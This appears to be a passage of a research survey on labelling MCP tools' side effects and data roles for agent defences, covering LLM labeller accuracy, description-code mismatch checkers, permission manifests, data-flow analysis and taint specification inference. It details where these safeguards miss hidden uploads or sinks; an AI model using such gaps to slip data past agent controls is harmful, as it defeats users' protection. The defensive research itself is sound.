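Stein's classification covers a much wider range, with 177,436 tools from public servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classed each tool as perception (gathering information), reasoning (processing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). Eight people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning then each labelled 100 tools without seeing the model's choice, whereas an earlier study that used a similar method for job tasks had asked people whether the model's choice was acceptable. Stein's labellers agreed with the model 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. When they chose the same broad category as the model, they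 agreed on the finer type, such as messaging or running code, 85% of the time, which implies agreement on both levels for about 69% of tools.

"Action" corresponds only roughly to having a side effect. Stein's prompt puts memory tools under reasoning, although storing a memory can change what the agent does later. It puts file operations under action, although Stein elsewhere gives read_file as an example of perception. The categories also cannot identify data roles, since searching a private database and searching the internet both count as perception. The model extracted the tool descriptions from README files, and these descriptions may differ from the definitions that a running server sends. These problems matter little for Stein's purpose of following broad trends, because a few wrong labels barely change an average over 177,436 tools, but an agent with a dozen tools needs each label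 to be right.

Yan's test is the closest to labelling unfamiliar tools for a defence. Yan selected 120 of 538 tools collected from 36 servers, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled them independently, using only the name, description and schema. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for action types and 0.89 for the other two labels on measures similar to kappa. Yan refined the prompt on 20 of the tools, then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the other 100.

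| What the model had to match | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| The main action | 90.0% |
| The exact set of actions | 69.0% |
| The kind of sensitive data, if any | 77.8% |
| Whether the tool affects anything outside the user's environment | 86.9% |

The difference between 90% and 69% matters for tools with more than one effect. If a tool reads files and also sends them somewhere, a model that labels only the reading may get the main action right but miss the sink. The model still did better on action labels than keyword matching, broad permission levels or copying the labels of the tool with the most similar text.

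The tools were deliberately chosen to be hard, which probably lowered these scores. But the annotators mostly agreed about the sensitive data, so ambiguity alone does not explain why the model differed from them on more than a fifth of the tools. In a separate run on all 120 tools, scored on main labels only, a language model matched the human consensus on data sensitivity 85.7% of the time. The prompt, the model and the scoring rule can evidently shift a result by several points.

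Claude Sonnet 5 is also newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o1, which dates from December 2024. It scored lower, but Yan's tools were harder and the labels were different, so the scores do not show that newer models are worse at labelling. No comparable test of the larger 2026 models appears to have been published.

A model can also label the same definition differently on different runs. Zhao and colleagues cite this randomness as a reason for human checks, and Yan's evaluation includes repeated runs to measure it. The proxy stores the labels from its first run, which keeps an agent's rules stable but also preserves any mistake that a second run might have avoided. A developer could run the labeller several times and treat any disagreement as "unsure". This would catch unstable labels, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

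### What causes the errors

The verb in a tool's name seems to cause some errors. "Navigate" suggests looking at something, which may be why o1 chose READ for the tool that opens web pages. Another tool in the same test creates a dispatch request for the emergency services. The model chose WRITE, as if the tool only added a record, while the annotators chose EXECUTE because calling it sends people to an address. "Update" may likewise have led the model to expect only a confirmation from the Facebook tool. A labeller that reads the whole definition can correct for a misleading verb only if the description or schema contradicts it.

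When a tool's description is vague, its label depends on how the instructions tell the model to handle uncertainty. Stein used a separate prompt to find servers that can make payments. One worked example in the prompt is a server with almost no documentation, and the sample answer assumes that it does not handle payments. This rule suits a survey that should not overcount payment servers, but in a defence it would let an undocumented payment tool run without a check. Ji and colleagues' format instead requires the model to choose a value even when none is justified. For the output of the terminal tool, the annotators chose GENERAL and the model chose PERSONAL, but neither label could be right for every command.

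Sometimes only an argument reveals a tool's role. Suppose a tool called create_report has the description "Create a report from the supplied text" and an optional argument called notify_url. The name and description suggest a harmless text tool, but the argument lets the agent send something to any address. MCP-SEC's prompt directs the model's attention to such arguments, but its example treats a web address only as a way to bring text in. A model that follows the example closely could label fetch_url an untrusted source and miss that the address can also carry data out. A schema can also show that an argument is less risky than it looks. If notify_url accepts only two addresses, both belonging to the user's company, an attacker cannot use it to send a password elsewhere.

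Tools that return private data often have names that don't suggest it. In their attack tests, Zhao and colleagues obtained private data through tools called printEnv, get_config and get_recent_tool_calls. A labeller has to know that environment variables and configuration files often contain passwords, and that a log of recent calls may include whatever the agent has read. The list of labels can also make a tool hard to classify. Yan divides sensitive data into health, credentials or identity, finance, location and personal communication, and a tool like search_notes fits none of these well, although the notes may contain all five.

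The reverse mistake occurs when a tool merely belongs to a sensitive field. Ji and colleagues' model labelled as PERSONAL a tool that shows reviews on Teladoc, a telemedicine service, and one that withdraws money from Venmo, but the annotators judged that neither returns personal data. The model may have labelled the tools by their subject rather than by the data they return.

The hardest errors to fix concern effects that are missing from the definition. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) describes a "visibility gap" between the definition, which the model can read, and the code, which it cannot. For example, the write_file tool also reports to a metrics module, but its definition doesn't include this. A stronger model, or one given a better prompt, might guess that tools of this kind sometimes report usage, but it could not know whether this one does.

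None of the accuracy figures above include such omissions as errors, because the human annotators had no access to the code either. A model could miss a hidden upload and still agree with the annotators on every label. Yan states that the labels reflect a tool's metadata and do not verify what the tool does when run.

### Working through sync_workspace

The schema of sync_workspace may reveal more than its vague description does. Suppose the server sends this definition:

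```json
{
  "name": "sync_workspace",
  "description": "Sync workspace data",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "remote": { "type": "string" },
      "prune": { "type": "boolean" }
    },
    "required": ["remote"]
  }
}
```

The description only repeats the name, so most of the evidence is in the two arguments. The "remote" argument accepts any text, which suggests the agent can choose the other end of the transfer. "Prune" is a common name for an option that deletes items missing from the other copy.

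| Possible label | Evidence in the definition | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or overwrites files | "prune", and the usual meaning of "sync" | Likely |
| External sink | "remote" accepts any text | Likely |
| Sensitive source | Nothing about what the tool returns | Unsure |
| Untrusted source | Nothing about what the tool returns | Unsure |

The other tools on the server could change these answers. If they include list_company_drives, the "remote" argument may accept only the names of company-owned drives, which would make the tool less likely to send data to an outsider. A labeller that receives the tool by itself would miss this clue.

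The tool might download a stranger's files but return only "12 files updated". It would then not count as an "untrusted source", because the label depends on the text a tool returns, and that text is harmless. But the stranger's text would now be on the user's disk, and a later call to read_file would return it. A declaration that treats local files as trusted would be wrong from then on. To notice this, the labeller has to consider what the tool leaves on disk as well as what it returns.

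The output format determines how much of this reasoning the model can record. MCP-SEC could record the tool as network access but has no label for the deletion and no way to mark the other roles as uncertain. Ji and colleagues' format could record WRITE and HIGH, but the model would have to guess whether the output is trusted and whether it is personal. Stein's format allows a single number or "None". Yan's could include both "delete" and "send", and low confidence would lead the proxy to ask the user, but this protects the user from an unsupported guess only if the model recognises that it is guessing.

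Two developers could also publish this exact definition for code that does different things. A labeller that reads only the definition and gives both tools the same specific label will be wrong about at least one. It can avoid this only by answering "unsure" or by assuming the worst about both, which causes some unnecessary blocks.

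## Checking the description against the source code

For many MCP tools, a labeller can read the code as well as the definition, and may find an upload, a deletion or an extra recipient that the definition leaves out. Several studies in 2026 compared descriptions with code on thousands of public servers, showing how often the description alone would mislead a labeller and how well a language model detects mismatches.

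### How often text and code disagree

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, by a team at Fudan University, has the most detailed count for individual tools. The team extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 open-source servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description. The Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, so a developer who omits the comment may publish a tool with only a name and a schema.

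The team ran an automated checker, DCIChecker, on the other 17,030 tools. It flagged the descriptions of 1,907 tools (11.2%) as inconsistent with their code. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers, 35% of the total, but 60% of them were on 183 servers that each had three or more. So one inconsistent description is a reason to doubt the others on the same server.

The team's definition of an inconsistency has two parts:

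inconsistent = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is the tool's function, and Ψ is the set of its effects on its surroundings. The claimed function must match the actual one exactly. The description must also include every actual effect, but it may list effects that never happen. The types of inconsistency affect labels differently.

| Type | Example | What a labeller that trusts the text may do |
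|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files", but the code searches only local ones | Add a surplus label |
| Undeclared function | An "echo" tool also returns a secret key | Miss a sensitive source |
| Different function | A "weather forecast" tool looks up exchange rates | Label the wrong tool altogether |
| Ambiguous description | "Process some data" | Guess |
| Undeclared change | A tool that saves code to a file also makes the file executable | Miss a side effect |
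| Undeclared leak | A "local" PDF converter uploads the file to an outside service | Miss an external sink |
| Undeclared resource use | A file search first builds an index of the whole disk | Miss the heavy load, which most label sets ignore |

Mismatched functions make up 75.2% of the flagged cases, and overclaiming alone makes up 35.4%. Overclaiming often causes only extra labels, but it is dangerous when the false claim concerns a safeguard. For example, one tool's description says the user must approve each order on a currency exchange, but the code submits the order immediately.

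The remaining 24.8% are undeclared side effects, which lead most directly to missing labels. That is about 473 tools, or 2.8% of those checked, so an agent with 40 tools picked at random would have about one of them. The figure is rough because it includes tools that merely use too many resources and leaves out tools with a hidden effect that the team counted under another type.

### Why other studies report different rates

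In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used gpt-4o-mini, a small, older language model, to compare descriptions with code across 10,831 servers. They counted 773 cases of missing side effects and 931 of undeclared behaviour, or about 7 and 9 cases per 100 servers. They also found 3,093 cases where the description omitted what a tool returns and 3,449 where it gave a parameter the wrong meaning. These last two defects hide data roles, because a labeller needs to know what a tool returns and where its arguments go. All these counts depend on how accurately that model analysed the code.

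Better descriptions may not solve the problem. In the same study, when several servers offered the same function, an agent picked the one with a well-written description 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This gives developers a reason to polish their descriptions, but a polished description can attract agents without disclosing every side effect.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, compared the code of whole servers with their documentation. Their system, MCPDiFF, uses a language model to summarise the functions in a server's code and those described in its README and other descriptive files, then measures how much the two summaries overlap. Of 10,240 servers, 1,393 (13.6%) had an overlap below 80%. One of them, longport-mcp, connects to a share-trading service, but its documentation omits the functions that submit and cancel orders.

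An omission from a README does not always mislead a labeller. If longport-mcp publishes submit_order as a tool, the tool's name alone shows that the server does more than read prices. The 13.6% therefore measures incomplete documentation more than misleading tool definitions.

Popular servers seem to have fewer severe mismatches than unpopular ones but more small ones, so popularity is not a reliable substitute for checking. Among servers with fewer than 10 GitHub stars, 3.5% had an overlap below 40%, and 53% matched their documentation completely. Of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars, none had an overlap below 40%, but only 4 matched completely.

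Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest defect rate in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, but they did not look at code. They had three language models rate the descriptions of 856 tools on six qualities, including a clear purpose, stated limitations and explained parameters. They found at least one defect in 97.1% of descriptions and an unclear purpose in 56%.

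Their standard requires at least three or four sentences, so "Get the weather forecast for a city" would fail even though it is enough to label get_forecast. A detailed description that omits an upload could also score well on all six qualities, so the ratings cannot show whether a description is accurate. Still, given the 56% figure, a labeller that has only the text often has to guess what a tool is for.

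### How DCIChecker compares text with code

The sync_workspace tool shows how the Fudan team's checker works. Suppose its code is public and looks like this:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def sync_workspace(remote: str, prune: bool = False):
    """Sync workspace data"""
    files = read_all(WORKSPACE)
    upload(files, remote)
    if prune:
        delete_missing(WORKSPACE, remote)
    usage.report("sync_workspace", len(files))
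    return f"{len(files)} files updated"
```

DCIChecker would go through these steps:

1. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, and records the tool's name, schema and description.
2. It collects the helper functions that this code calls within the same project, to a depth of three. Here they include read_all, upload and delete_missing. It does not follow calls into routine libraries, such as those for arithmetic or logging.
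3. It lists sensitive calls, such as network requests, commands and file deletions, with their arguments. A fixed web address stays in the list. The address in "remote" depends on the call, so DCIChecker replaces it with a placeholder.
4. It gives a language model the description and the collected code, and asks whether they agree.
5. It gives the model the same evidence in a separate prompt, and asks whether they disagree.
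6. If both answers match, including the type of inconsistency, DCIChecker accepts them. Otherwise, a third prompt has the model examine the code again, weigh both explanations and decide. This prompt tells it to disregard trivial differences.

For sync_workspace, the model might answer "yes" to step 4 because uploading is a normal part of syncing, and "yes" to step 5 because the description does not mention deletion. The result would then depend on the third prompt. DCIChecker does worst on vague descriptions like this one. It caught 26 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions that the team constructed as tests, but at least 38 of 40 for every other type.

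The code shows that the tool can delete files, so a labeller does not need to settle whether "sync" implies deletion. The tool can also send files to an address the agent chooses. It therefore has a side effect and is an external sink. It returns only a count, so it is neither a sensitive source nor an untrusted source. A labeller could not be sure of either of those last two labels from the definition alone. It is still unclear where usage.report sends its report, because it belongs to an outside library and the code above does not show the destination.

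Even when a tool's description agrees with its code, someone still has to declare the tool's side effects and data roles. DCIChecker only checks whether the description is safe to use as evidence for those labels.

### The effect of asking the opposite question

The two questions in steps 4 and 5 gave very different results. The Fudan team tested both with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 400 real tools. Human reviewers judged 197 of the tools inconsistent and 203 consistent. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

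| Question | Inconsistencies found, of 197 | False alarms, of 203 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they agree? | 93 | 4 | 47% | 96% |
| Do they disagree? | 197 | 53 | 100% | 79% |
| Both, then arbitration | 192 | 8 | 97.5% | 96% |

The model missed more than half of the 197 real problems when asked to confirm that the text and code agreed. It evidently had the information to find them, since it flagged all 197 when asked for disagreements. The two answers differed on 153 of the 400 tools, and arbitration decided those cases. A labeller that receives a description along with the code could also tend to accept the description, although nobody appears to have measured this for data roles.

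The team also built 280 inconsistent pairs by having a model alter good ones and a person choose the best versions. On these, the first question alone found 92% of the inconsistencies, nearly twice its rate on real tools. Real omissions are probably subtler than invented ones, so a labeller's score on invented tools may be a poor predictor of how it will do on a real server.

### Why DCIChecker's recall is probably about 83%

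The 97.5% recall is too high as an estimate for all 17,030 tools because of how the team chose its sample. It took 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had not. But DCIChecker flagged only 1,907 tools and left 15,123 unflagged. Each flagged tool in the sample represents about 10 tools, while each unflagged one represents about 76. The reviewers found 5 inconsistencies among the 200 unflagged tools, and these count for much more after weighting:

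- Inconsistent tools that DCIChecker flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- Inconsistent tools that it missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- Recall: 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

This estimate depends heavily on those 5 tools. A rate of 5 out of 200 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 5.7%, or roughly 120 to 870 missed tools, so recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The total of about 2,209 inconsistent tools would be 13% of those checked, slightly more than the 11.2% that DCIChecker flagged.

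The 96% precision needs no such correction, because the team sampled directly from the flagged tools. The correction does lower the precision of the second question when it is used alone. Only 8 of the 203 consistent tools in the sample came from the flagged group, so at least 45 of that question's 53 false alarms came from the unflagged group. Scaled up to all the tools, that would mean at least 3,400 false alarms and a precision below 40%, rather than 79%. Asking only "do they disagree?" would flag about a third of all tools. That is too many for a final answer, but the question could be a useful first filter for a reviewer who worries more about missed problems than extra work.

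The same sampling affects the comparison with other scanners.

| Checker | Constructed inconsistencies found, of 280 | Real inconsistencies found, of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 263 | 192 |
| MCPDiFF, as rebuilt by the Fudan team | 112 | 90 |
| Agent Scan | 69 | 50 |
| Bandit | 58 | 34 |
| Semgrep | 12 | 5 |
| MCP-Shield | 8 | 21 |

DCIChecker was almost certain to score best on the real tools, since 192 of the 197 were included because it had flagged them. The constructed cases are a fairer comparison, although the team designed them around its own list of types. DCIChecker still leads by a wide margin on them. The team designed it for this task, whereas Agent Scan and MCP-Shield look for security threats to agents, and Bandit and Semgrep look for insecure code.

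Bandit flagged 31 of the 40 constructed leaks, even though it uses fixed rules and no language model. It probably flagged risky calls in the code regardless of the description. That makes it poorly suited to checking whether a description is honest, but a labeller looking for external sinks needs to find those calls whether or not the developer disclosed them.

### Generating permissions from code

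*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) has models read a server's code and documentation to work out what permissions it needs, rather than check its description against the code. The models produce a manifest, a list of permissions similar to those of an Android app. The permissions come from a fixed vocabulary that includes reading files, writing files, contacting the network, reading environment variables and running commands. The server then runs inside a container that blocks whatever the manifest does not allow, and the user approves the specific folders and addresses.

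To produce a manifest, a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, explores the server's files and drafts a list of permissions with a reason for each. The software rejects permissions that lack a reason or fall outside the vocabulary. The model writes five drafts because its answers vary between runs. A larger model, gpt-5, then merges the drafts and can check them against the code. Bühler and colleagues produced two manifests, using different vocabularies, for each of 296 popular servers. This cost $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest.

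They report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes. This figure comes from a small group of developers. Bühler and colleagues posted 96 manifests on the servers' GitHub pages and asked the maintainers to check them. The percentages they give correspond to these numbers:

| Response | Manifests |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Accepted | 17 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |

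The 80.9% matches 17 acceptances out of 21 final verdicts. It counts whole manifests, not single permissions, and leaves out the four still under discussion. Counting those four as not yet accepted lowers the rate to 68%. Even if the developers who answered were typical, 21 verdicts would be consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 95%.

Bühler and colleagues also report 100% recall from this exercise, because no developer pointed out a missing permission. But maintainers, like MCP-SEC's reviewers, can spot a wrong entry more easily than a missing one. For example, one developer objected that the server only called online services and did not need to read files.

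A closer check did find omissions. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the 96 servers, spending about 20 minutes on each. The generated manifest matched the handwritten one for 28 servers, differed by one permission for 14, and differed by two or more for the other 6. The worst case was a server called Clerk, whose generated manifest lacked four permissions. Across all 48 servers, the models missed 23 permissions and added 6 that the researchers had not listed. Only one person labelled each server, so some of these differences may be human errors.

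Overall agreement was 96.4% (787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions), but many of those decisions were easy, since few servers use a camera or Bluetooth. The published precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 are also hard to reconcile with the counts. More labels were missing than surplus, so recall must be lower than precision when all the labels are pooled. Recall can be roughly estimated by assuming that the 48 servers resembled the full set, where the four most common permissions alone average 2.9 per server. That would give about 137 generated permissions, 131 of them correct. With 23 missing, recall would be about 85%, or slightly higher once rarer permissions are included.

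The merging step may have contributed to the omissions. Among the manifests that developers accepted, the drafts usually had the same permissions as the final version or more. Keeping every permission from any draft would probably reduce omissions but leave more surplus entries.

AgentBound can tolerate omissions better than information flow control systems such as FIDES. If AgentBound's manifest lacks a permission, the container blocks the action and the user finds out, whereas FIDES gives no warning when a "sensitive source" label is missing. An 85% recall might therefore be acceptable for AgentBound but dangerous for FIDES.

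The permissions are also less specific than data roles. About 83% of the 296 servers need network access, which covers both fetching a forecast and uploading a diary. A manifest also describes a whole server, while an agent's defences need a declaration for each tool.

### Following data through the code

Data-flow analysis, which follows a value through a program from where it enters to where it is used, can recover more of this detail. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a version for MCP servers. The paper's example is fetch_html, a tool that works much like fetch_url.

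The analysis first finds the code that handles calls to fetch_url, which takes some care because servers often pass every call through one shared function. It then traces the tool's arguments forward, following the web address through validation and helper functions to an outgoing network request. This shows that an argument can leave the machine, which suggests an external sink. The analysis also traces the tool's result backward and finds that the returned text came from the body of a web page. This shows that outside text reaches the agent, which suggests an untrusted source. Together, the two traces give both data roles of fetch_url without using the description.

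MCP-BiFlow consists mostly of fixed rules. It uses a language model only where the rules cannot decide, for example whether a value still depends on the caller after validation, or whether a returned value came from outside. In a set of reviewed findings, the full system found 424 confirmed instances of unsafe data flow. It found 324 without the model's help in identifying where data came from, and 287 without the step that finds each tool's code.

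Hou and colleagues built the system to find vulnerabilities, so its published scores do not measure labelling accuracy. It found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities, while the best of four other analysers found 11. That test contained no safe code, so it could not reveal false alarms. A run on 15,452 servers produced 549 groups of suspicious paths. From these, reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerabilities in 87 servers. They applied a strict standard, and many of the paths they rejected may still have been real movements of data.

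In the first round of review, the reviewers rejected 122 groups because the user's input did not control where a request went, and another 53 because the destination was effectively fixed or came only from configuration. A labeller would also have to work out whether the caller can choose the recipient, in order to distinguish fetch_url from a weather tool that always contacts the same company. A labelling system could adapt the same analysis for this, but it would need its own test against human labels.

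### What the source code does not show

Code on the user's side can show that a tool sends data out, but not what happens to the data afterwards. The PDF converter's code does not reveal whether the service deletes the uploaded file, keeps it or shares it with another company. Many MCP tools are thin wrappers around an online service, so most of what they do happens on someone else's computer. A call to a document service also does not show whether strangers can edit the documents it returns.

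Outside libraries cause a similar problem even when all the code runs locally. The Fudan team found that only 4.7% of the calls remaining at DCIChecker's depth limit led to more functions in the same project, so going deeper would add little project code. Another 43.3% led to external libraries, which DCIChecker does not follow. The libraries' source code may be public, but reading all of it would take much longer and could exceed the amount of text the model can handle.

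Some programs decide what to run only after they start. Hou and colleagues found a server that retrieves security reports from a website and passes the response to eval, a function that runs text as code. Whoever controls that response can decide what the tool does, and none of that code is in the repository. MCP-BiFlow can also miss tools whose handling functions are created while the program runs. Developers who want to hide something can use the same techniques. A cautious labeller could answer "unsure" or assume every side effect when it finds code like this.

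The published code may also differ from the program the agent calls. A developer can release a package that does not match the public repository, or change a hosted server without updating the package or the repository. To rely on labels based on the code, a user needs to run the same version that the labeller read. This is possible for a server installed locally at a fixed version, but rarely for one hosted by someone else.

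Outsiders cannot use any of these methods on closed-source tools. The inconsistency rates above come from public code, and the Fudan team's figures come from Python servers alone, so they may not hold for commercial servers. A company could run a checker on its private code and publish the labels, but its customers would have to trust those labels much as they now trust its description.

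## What inferring sources and sinks in software libraries has shown

Security researchers were inferring sources and sinks long before anyone built agents, because programs that search code for vulnerabilities need similar labels. These labels describe the functions in software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs call much as an agent calls a tool. Language models have found many sources and sinks missing from hand-written lists. But in one study GPT-4 missed 13% of the known sinks, and in another the best of four prompted models missed 24% of the known data movements.

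### How taint analysis works

Taint analysis checks a program for unsafe movements of data, usually without running it. The checker treats data from certain functions, called sources, as tainted. It follows this data through the code and raises an alert if it reaches a sink, an operation where it could do harm. It raises no alert if the data first passes through a sanitizer, a function that makes it safe. For example, an online shop might take a search term from a visitor's request and insert it into a database command. Without a sanitizer, a visitor could type part of a command and read other customers' orders.

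*InspectJS* (Dutta, Lahiri and colleagues, 2021) explains that taint analysis can check integrity and confidentiality policies, the same two kinds that FIDES enforces for agents.

The checker needs a list of which library functions are sources, sinks and sanitizers. It cannot generate this list on every run, because libraries are very large and their code may be unavailable. CodeQL, GitHub's code-checking program, comes with hand-written lists, but they have gaps. Its JavaScript list included findByIdAndUpdate, which finds and changes a database entry, but not the very similar findOneAndUpdate. CodeQL would have missed unsafe uses of the second function until Dutta and colleagues found the omission.

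### Learning from how programs use a library

Two early systems, Merlin (2009) and Seldon (2019), inferred missing labels from programs that already used a library. Suppose a program takes data from a known source, cleans it with a known sanitizer and passes it to an unfamiliar function. The programmer presumably had a reason to clean the data, so the unfamiliar function may well be a sink. Seldon combines many such chains into one optimisation problem and gives each function a score between 0 and 1 for each role.

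This reasoning ignores what the function does, so it makes some odd mistakes. In one program, the code cleans a login token, uses it in a database query and then prints it to a log. The logging function can look like a sink because, like the query, it comes after the sanitizer. InspectJS adjusts each score according to how closely the surrounding code resembles code around known sinks. It then groups similar predictions so that an engineer can dismiss many mistakes at once. Dutta and colleagues wanted the predictions to help people complete the hand-written list, and kept the engineer's review as the last step.

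Learning from how programs use a tool is hard when the tool is a new MCP tool, because few or no programs use it yet. Even with an established tool, the agent decides at run time what to do with the output, so there is often no code in which a programmer has handled that output cautiously.

### Labelling from names and signatures

A language model can label a function without seeing anyone use it. Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label functions in Java projects, in four steps:

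1. CodeQL lists the library functions that a project calls, along with the project's own public functions that other programs might call.
2. GPT-4 labels the functions in batches. For a library function, it sees the package, class, name and signature, which gives the types of the inputs and output. The prompt also describes one type of vulnerability and gives a few examples. For each sink, GPT-4 has to name the dangerous argument.
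3. CodeQL follows data through the project, using GPT-4's labels in place of its own.
4. GPT-4 reads the code around each alert and discards those that look harmless.

The second step is similar to labelling an MCP tool from its name and schema, except that an MCP tool usually also has a description.

The benchmark contained 120 known vulnerabilities in projects that averaged 300,000 lines of code. IRIS found 55 of them, and CodeQL alone found 27. GPT-4 found 87% of the sinks on CodeQL's list. Li, Dutta and Naik also manually checked about 120 of GPT-4's labels, choosing 30 at random for each vulnerability type. Just over 70% were correct, though with a sample that small, the true precision could be several points higher or lower. GPT-4 assigned roughly 15,800 source and sink labels to 230,000 candidates. At 70% precision, about 4,700 of those labels would be wrong.

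The 87% recall covers only sinks already on CodeQL's list, and the Java list concentrates on popular libraries, so we can infer little from that figure about how many obscure sinks GPT-4 missed. Recall for sources was lower, although Li, Dutta and Naik note that CodeQL's list includes too many sources.

GPT-4 never writes the code that tracks the data, and *Less Is More* (2026) describes this restriction as a successful design choice. The evidence for that is mixed. QLCoder, a system in which a model writes complete CodeQL queries, has a reported success rate of 53% on the same benchmark, compared with 46% for IRIS. Nobody has compared the two designs under controlled conditions.

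### Labelling from documentation

*DAINFER+* (Masoudian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses library documentation to label how a function moves data, and leaves the choice of sources and sinks to others. The four possible labels are read, write, insert and delete. A checker needs them to follow data through a function whose code is unavailable. For example, if a program inserts a password into a list and later reads the list, the checker must account for the fact that the read may return the password.

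DAInfer+ splits each description into simple sentences and passes them to an embedding model, a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. DAInfer+ then compares each sentence with a standard description of each of the four operations and picks the closest. For example, the function Stack.pop is documented as removing the top object and returning it. The part about removal scores 0.59 for similarity to "Removes something from a collection" and no more than 0.31 for the other three descriptions. DAInfer+ handles the part about returning the object separately, so it can give the function both labels.

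The test covered 1,045 functions from Java and Android libraries. Two researchers set the gold labels after reading both the source code and the documentation, so a model could be marked wrong for missing an effect that the documentation omitted. The test compared embedding models with language models prompted with and without worked examples.

| Labeller | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT-MPNet (embedding model) | 83.9% | 89.4% |
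| E5-Large (embedding model) | 84.7% | 87.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini, no examples | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, with examples | 76.5% | 87.1% |
| qwen2.5-coder, with examples | 75.1% | 94.7% |
| deepseek-v2, no examples | 24.7% | 87.3% |
| deepseek-v2, with examples | 65.0% | 67.1% |

The embedding models also took seconds, while gpt-4o-mini took about 15 minutes. But all the prompted models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the test does not show that an embedding model would beat a current large language model. Including examples in the prompt improved recall for every prompted model, and deepseek-v2's results show that a score can depend heavily on the prompt.

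The prompted models often identified only one of two actions in a sentence, such as the removal in "removes and returns". Yan's labeller had a similar weakness with MCP tools, matching human labels far more often on the main action than on the full set of actions. The models also listed effects that didn't exist. One attributed a write to Stack.contains, which only checks whether an item is present.

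The embedding models had trouble with incomplete documentation, such as an entry that only refers the reader to another function. Masoudian and colleagues added the missing context by hand, so a fully automatic version would probably score lower. Their method also assumes that developers choose accurate verbs and consistent names. This assumption is reasonable for the standard Java libraries but weaker for MCP tools, because Hasan and colleagues found that MCP tool descriptions often leave even the tool's purpose unclear.

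### Labelling from code with several agents

In *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection*, Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues (2026) gave the models much more evidence. Their system, SemTaint, can read all the code of a JavaScript package and the libraries it uses, and it divides the work among three agents.

The first agent runs on GPT-5 and searches for sources and sinks relevant to a given type of vulnerability. It proposes each one with an exact location and a confidence score. The software rejects any proposal that does not match a real point in CodeQL's map of the program, which removes invented locations. The agent runs three times, and SemTaint keeps every label that any run produces. By contrast, when AgentBound merged drafts, it may have dropped permissions that a server needed.

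The second agent, which runs on GPT-5-mini, identifies the function being called when CodeQL cannot. This matters in JavaScript, where CodeQL left about half of the calls in 938 packages unresolved. The third agent, also on GPT-5, decides whether an outside library passes taint on or removes it. It checks only the library calls that appear in an alert, which reduced the number to check in the main test from 6,639 to 449.

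Ghebremichael and colleagues started from 957 known vulnerabilities and selected 172 that CodeQL had missed and that suited their method. They used 10 to refine their system, SemTaint, and tested it on the other 162. It found 106, or 65%. Because CodeQL had missed every vulnerability in the test set, the result shows how many of those gaps SemTaint can fill, but not how the two tools would compare on all vulnerabilities. SemTaint's new source and sink labels were enough to find 81 of the 106. For the other 25, SemTaint also had to repair links between functions, and in three of those cases CodeQL's own labels would have been enough once the links were repaired.

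The main test of SemTaint did not measure false alarms. On the 10 cases used for refinement, 6 of 30 alerts were false. SemTaint also missed one vulnerability in those cases because its third agent wrongly decided that a library call made the data safe. On 10 popular packages, the system raised 34 alerts, of which 13 were real and came from 4 previously unknown vulnerabilities. In 10 of the others, the program had already cleaned the data. In the remaining 11, the package was working as intended, for example by passing a user's input to a shell.

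### Correct labels and useful lists

Those last 21 alerts were unhelpful even though their labels were correct and the paths from source to sink were real. Evaluations should therefore measure whether each label is correct separately from whether the whole list helps a checker find bugs. An agent's defence can have the same problem. For example, send_email is correctly labelled an external sink, but an alert about it is unhelpful when the user wants the agent to send a private document to their accountant.

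A list can also be useful despite many wrong labels. IRIS found 52 vulnerabilities with DeepSeekCoder, 3 fewer than with GPT-4, a much larger model. But DeepSeekCoder's labels were less precise, and IRIS's average rate of false alerts rose from 85% to 95%. Comparing only the number of vulnerabilities found would hide this difference in labelling quality. Li, Dutta and Naik argue that extra labels can help, because they widen the search and a later step can discard bad alerts. That step improved the results with GPT-4 and two other models, but made them worse with the smaller ones.

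When Li, Dutta and Naik mixed GPT-4's labels with CodeQL's, they found that a label's usefulness also depends on the other labels on the list.

| Sources labelled by | Sinks labelled by | Vulnerabilities found, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CodeQL | 27 |
| GPT-4 | CodeQL | 36 |
| CodeQL | GPT-4 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 55 |

The sinks GPT-4 identified were of little use until the sources it identified were included too, because an alert requires both ends of the path to be labelled. A confidentiality policy for an agent also requires both. If a labeller finds 87% of sensitive sources and 87% of external sinks, and its errors are independent, it will label both ends of a possible leak only 76% of the time.

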